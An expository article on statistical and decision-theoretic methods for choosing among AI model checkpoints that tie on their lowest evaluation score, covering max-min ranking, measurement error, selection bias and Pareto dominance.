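# Choosing among AI models that tie on their worst evaluation score

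## How a worst-case score ranks checkpoints and policies

The worst-case score of an AI model is its lowest result on a set of tests. A developer with several versions of a model can rank them by this score and keep the one with the highest. This guards against releasing a model with one glaring weakness. However, it often doesn't produce a single winner, because several versions can tie for the highest worst-case score but otherwise differ widely.

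### Candidates and evaluation suites

Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters in many small steps, and developers save the parameters at intervals. Each saved state, called a checkpoint or snapshot, is a working model that the developer can test and could in principle release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the language models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company tested several snapshots of each model with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidates. It generally repeated all its evaluations on each one. The best snapshot depended on the test, with some doing better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and others on cyber or autonomy.

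In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards, the developer chooses among policies. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Training runs that start from different random numbers usually produce different policies. A candidate is any model, checkpoint or policy that the developer could select.

The evaluation suite is the set of tests the developer runs on every candidate. Anthropic's suite for harmful content gave each model tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests. To detect models that refuse too much, it also included a large set of harmless requests on touchy subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home. A further benchmark tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A model that declined everything would get full marks on the harmful requests but fail every harmless one. When tests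 conflict like this, a candidate will rarely come first on all of them, so the developer needs a rule for weighing the results.

### The max-min rule

Suppose the suite has n evaluations, and let sᵢ(c) be the result of candidate c on evaluation i, with higher numbers better. (Developers must first turn round a measure such as the refusal rate on harmless requests, for instance by subtracting it from 100.) The score vector of c lists all its results:

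s(c) = (s₁(c), s₂(c), …, sₙ(c))

The worst-case score is the smallest entry in this list, and the max-min rule selects a candidate whose smallest entry is as large as possible:

c* ∈ argmax over c of [ min over i of sᵢ(c) ]

The argmax, or tied set, is the set of all candidates that reach the maximum. The rule picks a single candidate only if this set has one member; otherwise it permits any member and gives no reason to prefer one. The same formula applies to policies, with environments in place of evaluations. In that case, sᵢ(c) is the expected return of policy c in environment i, which is the average total reward the policy collects there.

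A worst-case score is the lowest score among the evaluations that somebody chose to include, so a candidate could do worse on one that was left out. Adding an evaluation can lower a candidate's worst-case score but never raise it. Each evaluation also has a narrow scope. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that a benchmark score measures only a model's responses to the benchmark, not the product that a firm later builds on the model or the work after a human has reviewed it.

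Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, established the rule in decision theory. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) considers an experimenter who must pick a procedure without knowing which probability distribution generates the data. Under each possible distribution, a procedure has a risk, which is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of making observations. Wald's minimax solution is the procedure whose greatest risk is smallest, which is the max-min rule with the sign reversed. He thought it generally reasonable when prior probabilities over the distributions don't exist or are unknown to the experimenter. How much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper is disputed, according to the biography on MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar formula in his theory of justice. His difference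 principle arranges social and economic inequalities "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*). *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) says that this criterion of equity and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and Rawls later held that the rule alone cannot justify the principle.

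A developer with an evaluation suite does not face exactly the problem that Wald or Rawls described. In Wald's problem only one of the possible distributions is the true one, whereas a released chatbot meets harmful requests, trick prompts and programming tasks. In Rawls's problem every position belongs to a person with a claim of their own, but an honesty score does not measure anyone's welfare. Wald's description does fit the choice of a policy for an unknown environment well. For a suite of different tests, the case for the rule has to rest on the simpler claim that strength in one area does not make up for failure in another.

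Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, develops that argument for general intelligence. An average treats abilities as compensable: a brilliant result in one offsets a dismal result in another. Fourati sets the average and the minimum at two points of a single family, the generalized means, in which an exponent p controls how much offsetting the measure allows:

Mₚ = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

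At p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more (p = −1 gives the harmonic mean), and as p goes to minus infinity only the lowest score counts. Fourati supports the strict end of this range by citing human cognition, where reasoning depends on working memory, and engineered systems that can do no more than their weakest component allows. This reasoning applies only partly to a safety suite, because weak coding does not weaken a model's refusals. The argument is strongest where a failure harms someone, because a model's skill at writing software does not help a person hurt with the help of instructions it should have withheld.

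The main objection is that the rule ignores every score but the lowest. Fourati raises it too, saying that the pure minimum is often too sparse to be practical because it changes only when the weakest score improves. This can hide large differences between models. For example, in Fourati's paper, GPT-4 (2023) averaged 27 and GPT-5 (2025) averaged 58 across ten cognitive domains scored from 0 to 100. But the two models tie on their worst-case scores, because GPT-4 scored zero in visual processing and GPT-5 scored zero in storing long-term memories.

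Diaz (2024) met the same problem on a larger scale in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, which draws on Rawls to rank search engines and recommender systems by how well they serve the people they serve worst. In the TREC 2021 passage-ranking task, a contest between search systems, 83% of the entries tied when Diaz compared them by their worst result on a standard measure of the quality of the top ten hits. Most systems have a minimum of zero, either because each fails on a different query or because they all fail on the same few. In economists' terms, a ranking by the minimum satisfies the weak Pareto principle, under which raising every score counts as an improvement, but violates the strong one, under which raising a single score is enough if no other score falls (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*).

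### Four candidates tied at 60

In an invented example, a developer scores five candidates, P, Q, R, S and T, from 0 to 100 on each of five evaluations. The evaluations measure how often a candidate refuses harmful requests, how often it withstands jailbreaks, how honest its answers are, how well it helps with ordinary requests, and how many programming tasks it solves.

| Candidate | Refusal of harmful requests | Jailbreak resistance | Honesty | Helpfulness | Coding | Worst-case score |
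|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 60 |
| Q | 88 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 60 |
| R | 80 | 75 | 78 | 60 | 76 | 60 |
| S | 85 | 62 | 60 | 95 | 96 | 60 |
| T | 92 | 59 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 59 |

P, Q, R and S tie for the highest worst-case score, 60. P and Q are weakest against jailbreaks, R in helpfulness, and S in honesty. P and Q differ by two points on refusals and have equal scores everywhere else. S scores far higher than the other three in helpfulness and coding, and well below them in honesty.

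A developer who applies the rule strictly must reject T because it falls one point short on one evaluation, even if that difference is within the test's measurement error. T scores 90 or more on the other four evaluations and beats P on all of them, by about twenty points on three. Reynolds observes that an aggregate score in a benchmark report can hide differences that matter to a later decision. Here, the four candidates that score 60 in the last column differ clearly in the rest of the table.

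### The assumption of a common scale

To find the lowest score in a row of the table, the developer has to compare an honesty score with a coding score. Whether that comparison means anything depends on how hard the tests are and how strictly graders mark them. On Anthropic's harmful requests, for example, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 all gave harmless responses between 98.4% and 99% of the time. A score of 90 would be very poor on that test, while 60 on a difficult programming test might be excellent.

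Welfare economists have worked through this problem with people in place of tests. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, traces the analysis to Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). To say which of two societies treats its worst-off member better, one must be able to compare one person's welfare in the first society with another person's in the second. Sen called for making such assumptions explicit, and the usual way is to ask which changes to the welfare numbers would preserve the information in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, welfare levels are comparable between people when any order-preserving change to the numbers keeps that information, provided that everyone's numbers change in the same way. If each person's numbers may change in a different way, comparisons between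 people become meaningless, and so does the term "worst-off".

The same analysis applies when evaluations replace people and candidates replace societies. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) lists benchmark research that has made this substitution since 2015. The max-min rule then requires score levels to be comparable across evaluations, so R's 60 in helpfulness must be exactly as bad as S's 60 in honesty.

Suppose the graders of the helpfulness test, who used to mark each answer as pass or fail, start giving every failed answer half credit. This halves each candidate's shortfall from 100. R's helpfulness score rises from 60 to 80, P's and Q's from 72 to 86, T's from 94 to 97 and S's from 95 to 97.5. The candidates haven't changed, and their order on helpfulness is the same. But R's lowest score is now its 75 for jailbreak resistance, while the three candidates it had tied with are still at 60, so R wins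 outright.

The same change of convention on a different test gives a different winner:

| Evaluation with half credit for failures | P | Q | R | S | T | Selected by the max-min rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 | P, Q, R, S |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 | P, Q, R, S |
| Jailbreak resistance | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 79.5 | T |
| Honesty | 60 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 59 | S |
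| Helpfulness | 60 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 59 | R |
| Coding | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 | P, Q, R, S |
| All five | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79.5 | P, Q, R, S |

Giving half credit on jailbreaks even brings in T, which the rule had excluded. Giving half credit on all five tests does not change the tied set, as the theory predicts when the same transformation is applied to every evaluation. So the tie at 60 depends partly on the candidates and partly on marking schemes that five different teams may have designed independently.

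Averaging also requires assumptions of this sort. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a proposal for ranking systems on many tasks, notes that taking the mean implies that all the task metrics are homogeneous. However, an average needs only comparable differences, so that a ten-point gain means the same on every test, and does not need comparable levels. Suppose the helpfulness test becomes slightly easier and every candidate gains five points on it. Each average rises by one point, which leaves their order unchanged, but the order of the minimums changes because R's minimum rises to 65 and R wins alone. A test that is harder than the others by the same amount for every candidate can therefore affect a ranking by minimums without affecting a ranking by averages.

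How much this matters depends on what the scores measure. Diaz compared results on one metric across many queries, and a policy designer usually compares returns from one reward function across several environments, so a common scale is at least plausible for both. A suite that tests both honesty and coding has no such shared measure. The Encyclopedia's entry similarly says that when welfare has several dimensions, compelling results require comparability across those dimensions as well as across people.

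If the developer can compare score levels across evaluations, there is a real argument for the max-min rule. Roberts reports that when only levels are comparable, a ranking that meets a few standard conditions must follow the score at one fixed position, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the highest, and that a mild equity requirement makes it the lowest. A developer who can say that 60 in honesty is worse than 70 in coding, but not whether five points of honesty outweigh ten of coding, therefore has reason to look at the minimum. One of the standard conditions is anonymity, which means that swapping the names on the scores doesn't change the ranking. This is basic fairness among citizens, but among evaluations it means that a shortfall in coding counts as much as an equal shortfall in jailbreak resistance, and a developer who fears jailbreaks more has no reason to accept that.

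If scores on different evaluations can't be compared at all, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. With three or more candidates, and given Arrow's other conditions, the only ranking methods left are those in which a single evaluation decides the order of any two candidates it scores differently, whatever the other evaluations show.

An intermediate option is to set a pass mark on each evaluation. Wald made a similar suggestion, remarking that when errors are of completely different kinds, such as loss of life and loss of money, it may be desirable to set a bound on one part of the risk. With pass marks, the developer has to defend only the claim that a candidate is good enough on each test, and can rank candidates by how many tests they fail. The Encyclopedia's entry treats "good enough" judgments as a separate and weaker kind of comparability. The change of grading doesn't affect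 which candidates pass, as long as the pass marks are adjusted to match. With a pass mark of 60 on all five tests, P, Q, R and S pass everything and T fails one. After half credit is introduced on helpfulness, the pass mark on that test becomes 80, R scores exactly 80, and the same four candidates pass.

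## When two worst-case scores count as tied

In the example, P, Q, R and S tie exactly at 60, and T is one point behind. But each score is an estimate from a limited number of test items, and different items might have put T ahead of P. Candidates tie within measurement error when chance could easily produce the gap between their scores. Exact ties result from how a test turns performance into a number, and near ties from the small number of items in it.

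### What makes scores exactly equal

Many exact ties occur at the end of a scale. No candidate can score below 0 or above 100, so a test that is far too hard or far too easy gives the same result to candidates of quite different ability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, contains an example at the bottom of a scale. In a benchmark called ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Claude Sonnet 5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, both completed none. The benchmark also counts intermediate steps, up to 16 for each flaw, and here Sonnet 5 averaged 4.18 against 3.07 for the older model. (A low score is the safer result on this test, but the effect on ties is the same.)

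Coarse scoring produces ties anywhere on the scale. A test with ten pass-or-fail items has only eleven possible results. Two candidates that each have an independent 60% chance of passing each item will tie about 18% of the time on ten items and about 4% on 200. Rounding the 200-item scores to whole points, as in the table of the five candidates, raises the 4% to about 8%.

When a developer takes the minimum over individual items or environments, a single item that every candidate fails sets all their minimums to zero, so they all tie. Deleting that item can break the tie even though the candidates haven't changed. So a developer should check which items set the minimums before choosing a tie-breaking rule. If one item with a faulty answer key sets them all, the solution is to fix the test.

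### Ties among search engines and recommender systems

Diaz counted ties across 27 collections of results, 24 from tracks of the TREC search contest and three from recommender systems for films, books and beers. Each collection held between 5 and 110 systems. The main analysis scored every system on each query or user by average precision, which is higher when relevant results appear nearer the top of the list.

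The study then ordered the systems by several methods. Besides the minimum and the ordinary average, these included:

- leximin, which goes on to the second-lowest score and beyond when the lowest are equal
- leximax, which does the same from the highest score downwards
- the geometric mean, which low scores pull down more than they do an ordinary average
- the share of queries with at least one relevant result in the top ten
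- a measure of performance on the worst quarter of queries

Diaz compared orderings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table shows six of the collections and the totals for all 27.

| Collection | Systems | Tied under the minimum | Tied under leximin | τ, leximin and minimum | τ, leximin and average |
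|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004 | 110 | 54 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Core 2018 | 72 | 16 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Web 2009 | 48 | 46 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Passage ranking 2021 | 63 | 51 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Legal 2006 | 34 | 34 | 0 | none | 0.49 |
| MovieLens | 21 | 21 | 0 | none | 0.68 |
| All 27 collections | 1,282 | 740 | 55 | | |

In five collections, including all three from recommender systems, all systems tied under the minimum, so there was no ranking from which to compute a correlation. Across all collections, 58% of systems tied with at least one other under the minimum, compared with 4% under leximin. The 55 systems that still tied under leximin are probably near-copies of one another, since the same number of systems tied under the ordinary average in every collection.

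Leximin generally agreed well with the other methods that emphasise poor results, with τ mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. On Robust 2004, it was 0.67 for the geometric mean and 0.68 for the worst quarter of queries. Agreement with the average was weaker, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and agreement with leximax was usually weaker still (0.19 on Robust 2004). Agreement with the minimum was low on Web 2009 because the minimum left 46 of the 48 systems tied, which gave little ranking to compare, and not because the two methods preferred different systems.

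The number of systems tied on their worst score also depended on the metric. On Robust 2004, 54 systems tied when Diaz scored each query by average precision, but all 110 tied when the score was the share of relevant results among the first ten. A relevant document far down the list raises average precision slightly but doesn't affect the share in the first ten. Under leximin, 2 systems tied with either metric. In another experiment on the same data, removing digits from the scores or setting low scores to zero made the leximin ranking converge on the ranking by average score. When every query is either a pass or a fail, the two rankings are identical because both order systems by their number of failures.

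These counts overstate how often a suite of model evaluations would tie exactly. Diaz took each minimum over single queries in the search tracks (between 39 and 249 of them) and over thousands of users in the recommender data, so each system had many chances to score zero. In a suite like the one in the example, each of the five scores is a percentage over many items, so a candidate that fails one item loses only half a point.

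### Safety scores near 100%

Models scored in percentages can still tie exactly if the tests are easy. Anthropic tests its models on 300 election-related prompts that break its rules and 300 harmless ones. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), five of the six models in the Sonnet 5 card declined every prompt that broke the rules. The sixth, Claude Fable 5, scored 99.33%, or two failures. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt, all four models tested scored 100% on both sets, so they would tie with a worst-case score of 100 in a suite with only those two tests.

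Scores on other tests are close but not equal. For harmful requests about child safety, three of the six models had a harmless response rate of 100% and the other three at least 99.88%. Anthropic is replacing its main benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads) with one that has more varied scenarios, because Claude models have come so close to the maximum score on the current one.

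However, a ceiling on one test does not affect the worst-case score if the candidates do worse elsewhere. In the same card, a test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm gave the six models between 54% and 74% for appropriate behaviour without a system prompt. The margins of error ran from 9 to 14 points. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 74%, a gap that the company describes as not statistically significant. If these are 95% margins, ten points either side of 63% corresponds to only about 90 independent conversations. So the max-min rule can turn on the least precise test in the suite, while the tests with tiny margins have no influence. (Anthropic also warns against comparing its multi-turn scores across risk areas, because each has its own marking rubric.)

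Pooling results across kinds of task can also create an exact tie. In a contest where experts tried to hijack the models with prompt injections, 0.19% of attacks succeeded against both Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was weakest when using tools, where 0.35% of attacks succeeded, and Opus 4.8 was weakest in coding, where 0.41% did. A developer who compared each model's worst kind of task would not have found a tie, although 0.06 percentage points is a very small difference to act on.

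### Standard errors of scores and differences

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. A candidate's true score is its average over that population, and the standard error measures how far an observed score typically lies from it. For a candidate that passes a share p of n independent items,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

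Suppose the jailbreak test in the example has 200 items, of which P withstands 120 and T withstands 118. The standard error of P's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so P's true score could plausibly be from 53 to 67.

A difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If the developer had tested P and T on separate samples of 200 items, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.5² + 3.5²), about 4.9 points, and T's deficit of one point would be only a fifth of it. Giving both candidates the same items usually narrows the error. A sample with an unusual number of easy jailbreaks raises both scores, and this shared luck cancels out in the subtraction. In Miller's formula, r is the correlation between the two candidates' results on the individual items:

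SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

With r = 0.5, the standard error falls from 4.9 points to 3.5. It falls further if the candidates nearly always agree. Suppose P and T differ on only ten of the 200 items, with P passing six of those and T the other four. The standard error is then about 1.6 points, still larger than the 1-point gap between them.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb derived from more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On many tests, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about as large as one model's own standard error. For P and T, that is again about 3.5 points. Even if P really were one point better, T would beat it more than a third of the time on a fresh set of 200 shared items. Closely related models can have smaller paired errors than the rule suggests, which helps developers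 compare checkpoints from one training run.

Wang also separates data noise, which comes from the choice of items, from prediction noise, which arises because a model may answer the same item differently on another attempt. Reducing data noise requires more items, but averaging over repeated attempts reduces prediction noise, which is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, if the comparison ignores the pairing, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with repeated attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. A developer facing a near tie can therefore often learn more by running the same test several times.

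A gap that isn't statistically significant does not show that two candidates are equal. With a paired standard error of 3.5 points, a 200-item test would detect a true difference of five points only about 30% of the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference on a single item. In Miller's example, where V is 1/9, confirming a three-point difference takes about 970 items. Under Wang's rule of thumb, V is 0.24 at a score of 60%, so confirming the one-point gap between P and T would take nearly 19,000 items. Some safety tests are that large. On Anthropic's main set of harmful requests, Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.71% and Sonnet 5 scored 96.65%, with margins of about 0.15 points. A gap of about one point is well outside that error.

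All these figures assume independent items. Jailbreak tests may contain many variants of one trick, and a model that resists the first variant will probably resist the rest. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the real errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported, and many apparent wins should count as near ties.

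### Perfect scores on small and large tests

The standard error formula fails at the ends of the scale. If a candidate refuses all of 100 harmful requests, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, as if the developer knew for certain that the candidate would never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists this among several failures of the usual method on small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

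A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If each request independently has a probability f of causing a failure, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

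If a model handles 100 requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. After 1,000 requests without a failure, it is about 0.3%. Both models would score 100, but at these upper bounds, a million similar requests would produce 30,000 failures from the first and 3,000 from the second. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives slightly higher limits of 3.7% and 0.4%. For a model with no failures on the 300 election prompts, the bound is 1%, so such models can't be distinguished from Claude Fable 5, which had two failures.

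The bound only covers requests like those in the test. People trying to break a safeguard choose their own prompts instead of sampling at random from the developer's list, and Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

### Why the lowest observed score is too low

The errors discussed so far are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but taking the minimum of several scores biases the result downward. A candidate's lowest observed score can't be higher than its observed score on the test where it is truly weakest. This is true whatever the errors are, so on average the observed minimum must be at or below the true minimum.

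A candidate model whose true score is 60 on each of five independent 200-item tests will get observed scores that vary around 60 with a standard error of 3.5 points. The developer records the lowest. The expected minimum of five independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-case score is about 56. With ten such tests, it would be below 55.

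*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines this kind of error in fairness research, where analysts compare a model's accuracy across groups of people. It shows that common summaries, such as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, exaggerate the true differences because they ignore sampling error. The exaggeration is worst when some groups are small, and it can suggest a disparity where none exists. Similarly, a short test in an evaluation suite is more likely than a long one to produce the lowest score by chance.

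The bias is large for a candidate with several scores near its minimum, because any of them could come out lowest, and small for one with a single clear weakness. In the example, R's next score is 15 points above its minimum, but S has 60 for honesty and 62 for jailbreak resistance. If the scores in the table were the true ones, repeating the whole suite with 200 new items per test would on average give R a worst-case score of 60 and S a score of about 58.9. The max-min rule would therefore tend to favour R, although the two have equal true worst-case scores.

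### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the best of several candidates introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose ten candidates all have a true score of 60 on the same 200-item test, with independent errors. Their highest observed score will average 1.54 standard errors above 60, or about 65. The winner is no better than the others and should score about 60 on a new set of items.

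*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for cases in which the candidates do differ. The best observed score overstates the winner's true score on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the observed scores, κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws for n candidates (1.54 for ten), and h² is the share of the variation that reflects real differences. If the candidates are all equal, h² is zero and the whole lead is luck. If true scores vary as much as the errors do, h² is 0.5, σ is 4.9, and the overstatement is still almost 4 points.

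The bias is smaller when all the candidates face the same items, because the luck they share gives none of them a lead. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the ten equal candidates would average about 64. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect in automated searches for classification models on 58 datasets. After ten candidates, the best test score was 0.13 percentage points higher than that of the model a separate validation set would have picked. After eighty, the gap was 0.27 points. Both gaps are much smaller than the four or five points in the calculation, so the calculation illustrates the risk with small tests but does not predict the bias in every search.

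A developer who applies the max-min rule makes both errors at once. If ten candidates all have a true score of 60 on each of five tests, with independent measurement errors, each candidate's observed minimum averages 56, and the highest of the ten minimums averages about 59. The two errors nearly cancel here only because of the particular numbers. If the developer then repeats all five tests on the winner with new items, its worst score will average 56 again, and the model will seem to have become about three points worse.

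The usual remedy is to choose models on one set of items and measure them on another. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) splits each leaderboard benchmark at random into two halves, ranks the models on the first, and scores the selected ones on the second. Because the second half isn't used to select models, its scores are unbiased if the items are independent. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same split to checkpoints and measures the bias as the drop in the winner's advantage from the first half to the second.

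Fresh items correct the winner's score on each test, but taking the minimum of the new scores brings back the downward bias. An evaluator can avoid this by recording which test was lowest in the first round and using the new score on that test alone. For a candidate whose true score is 60 on every test, this gives 60 on average. For other candidates it can be too high, because the test that came lowest by chance may not be the one on which they are truly weakest. Splitting 200 items into halves of 100 also raises the standard error of a score near 60 from 3.5 points to 4.9, so more candidates end up in a near tie.

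## Removing candidates that another matches or beats on every evaluation

P beats Q by two points on refusals and equals it on the other four evaluations, so a developer who trusts the tests has a reason to prefer P and none to prefer Q. Candidate c dominates candidate d if c scores at least as high on every evaluation and higher on at least one:

sᵢ(c) ≥ sᵢ(d) for every i, and sⱼ(c) > sⱼ(d) for some j

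A candidate that no other dominates is called Pareto efficient, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

P dominates Q, but there is no dominance between any other pair in the tied set, because P and Q lead on refusals, R leads on jailbreaks and honesty, and S leads on helpfulness and coding. Removing dominated candidates therefore leaves P, R and S. T, which is outside the tied set, is also efficient because it has the highest refusal score of all five models. It would dominate P if it did not score one point lower on jailbreaks.

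### Why the max-min rule can select Q

The max-min rule guarantees only weak Pareto efficiency, which means that no other candidate beats the chosen one on every evaluation. A candidate that did would have a higher lowest score, so the rule would have chosen it instead. P beats Q only on refusals, which is not Q's weakest evaluation, so their lowest scores tie and the rule permits either.

A developer can find the dominated candidates in the tied set by comparing its members only with each other. Any candidate that dominates a member has a lowest score at least as high as that member's. Since no candidate has a higher lowest score than the tied members, it must be in the tied set too.

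A finite tied set always has at least one undominated member. We can find one by starting with any member and moving to another that dominates it, until no member dominates the current one. This search must end because there are finitely many candidates and each move raises the sum of the scores, so we never return to an earlier candidate.

By the same reasoning, picking the member of the tied set with the highest sum always gives an undominated candidate, because anything that dominated it would also be in the tied set and have a higher sum. In the example, the sums are 366 for P, 364 for Q, 369 for R and 398 for S, so this method selects S. (T's sum is 430, but T is not in the tied set.) The guarantee also holds for weighted sums, as long as every weight is positive. If refusals count eight times as much as each other test, P has the highest total, and if jailbreaks count four times as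 much, R does. But if refusals had a weight of zero, P and Q would have equal totals even though P dominates Q. The fact that an average avoids Q doesn't settle whether it is a good way to choose among P, R and S.

When there are infinitely many options, every one of them may be dominated by another. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A decision-maker picks any number x ≥ 0 and receives x × z, where z lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, z = 0, every x yields nothing, so all choices tie. For any other z, a larger x yields more, so each choice is dominated by any larger one.

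In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves the corresponding theorem for policies in a finite number of possible environments. If the set of achievable return vectors is compact (closed and bounded), every max-min policy is weakly efficient and at least one is fully efficient, though others may not be. The fully efficient policy in the proof is one that maximises the sum of returns among the tied policies.

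In the counterexample, an agent does not know which of two environments it is in. Action A earns a return of 1 in the first environment and wastes a turn in the second. Action B earns 4 in the second and wastes a turn in the first. Each wasted turn halves the agent's later returns. No policy can earn more than 1 in the first environment, and earning 1 there requires playing A immediately. If A wastes the turn, the agent must be in the second environment, where playing B next earns 2. A policy that wastes one more turn before playing B earns only 1 there. The returns of the two policies are (1, 2) and (1, 1), so they tie on their worst case although the first dominates the second.

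### Dominance across a range of scenarios

Robust optimisation is a branch of operations research that looks for decisions whose worst outcome, over a set of scenarios, is as good as possible. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, brought dominance into it for linear problems of the form

max over x of [ min over p in U of pᵀx ]

Here x lists the decisions, such as the amount to invest in each asset, p lists the uncertain payoffs per unit, and U is the set of scenarios that p might take. A solution is robustly optimal if it reaches the highest worst-case value. A robustly optimal solution is also *Pareto* robustly optimal if no other solution does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) describes this as a problem with a separate objective for each scenario, which usually means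 infinitely many objectives. The scenarios correspond to the evaluations in a suite.

Nobody can add up infinitely many scores one by one, but a single well-chosen scenario does the same job. The method has two steps:

1. Solve the robust problem to find the best worst-case value.
2. Among the solutions that reach this value, choose the best one for some scenario p̂ in the interior of U, away from its edges.

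Suppose another solution y dominated the chosen x and was better in scenario q. Because p̂ is in the interior, it is a weighted average of q and some other scenario in U, with positive weight on q. Payoffs are linear in p, and y does no worse than x in the other scenario, so y would beat x at p̂. This contradicts the choice of x in the second step. Using an interior scenario thus rules out dominated solutions, as the positive weights do in the sum. According to Iancu and Trichakis, the extra problem has the same complexity as the original one, so the added computation is limited.

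In a small example of the method, three nodes are joined in a triangle, and a "cut" separates one node from the other two. The value of a cut is the total weight of the two links it severs. The links from node 1 to nodes 2 and 3 each have weight 4 + 2μ, and the link between nodes 2 and 3 has weight 3 + μ, where μ is an unknown number from −1 to 1. The aim is to find the cut with the greatest value.

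| Node separated | Value of the cut | μ = −1 | μ = 0 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 + 4μ | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 + 3μ | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 + 3μ | 4 | 7 | 10 |

All three cuts have a worst-case value of 4, so the max-min rule allows any of them. Separating node 1 is better than the other two cuts at every value of μ except the worst case. Using μ = 0 as the interior scenario in the second step therefore selects that cut, whereas using μ = −1 would only reproduce the tie.

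Iancu and Trichakis ran experiments on portfolio optimisation, inventory management and project management, and report that Pareto robustly optimal solutions have "a significant potential upside" over those from the classical method. *Dan Iancu and Nikos Trichakis*, a citation by the operations research society INFORMS, makes the stronger claim that these solutions have a significant upside "at no extra cost or downside".

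That is true of the worst case, which stays the same, but an undominated solution can still do worse than a dominated one in some scenarios. S is undominated and Q is dominated, yet S scores ten points lower than Q on honesty and three points lower on refusals. A developer about to release Q would lose those points by switching to S, but could switch to P without a lower score on any evaluation. Iancu and Trichakis also give a version of the method that avoids such losses. It starts from a given solution and finds the change that improves the result most at p̂ without making it worse in any scenario. If no such change exists, the solution is already Pareto robustly optimal. Starting from Q, this version leads to P, whereas maximising the sum over the whole tied set leads to S.

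### Decisions that leave room for a later one

Some problems involve two decisions, the second made after more information arrives. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) extended Pareto robust optimality to one such problem, and Bertsimas and colleagues developed a general theory for linear two-stage problems. A first decision and a rule for making the second are together Pareto adaptive robustly optimal if they achieve the best worst case and no other such pair dominates them.

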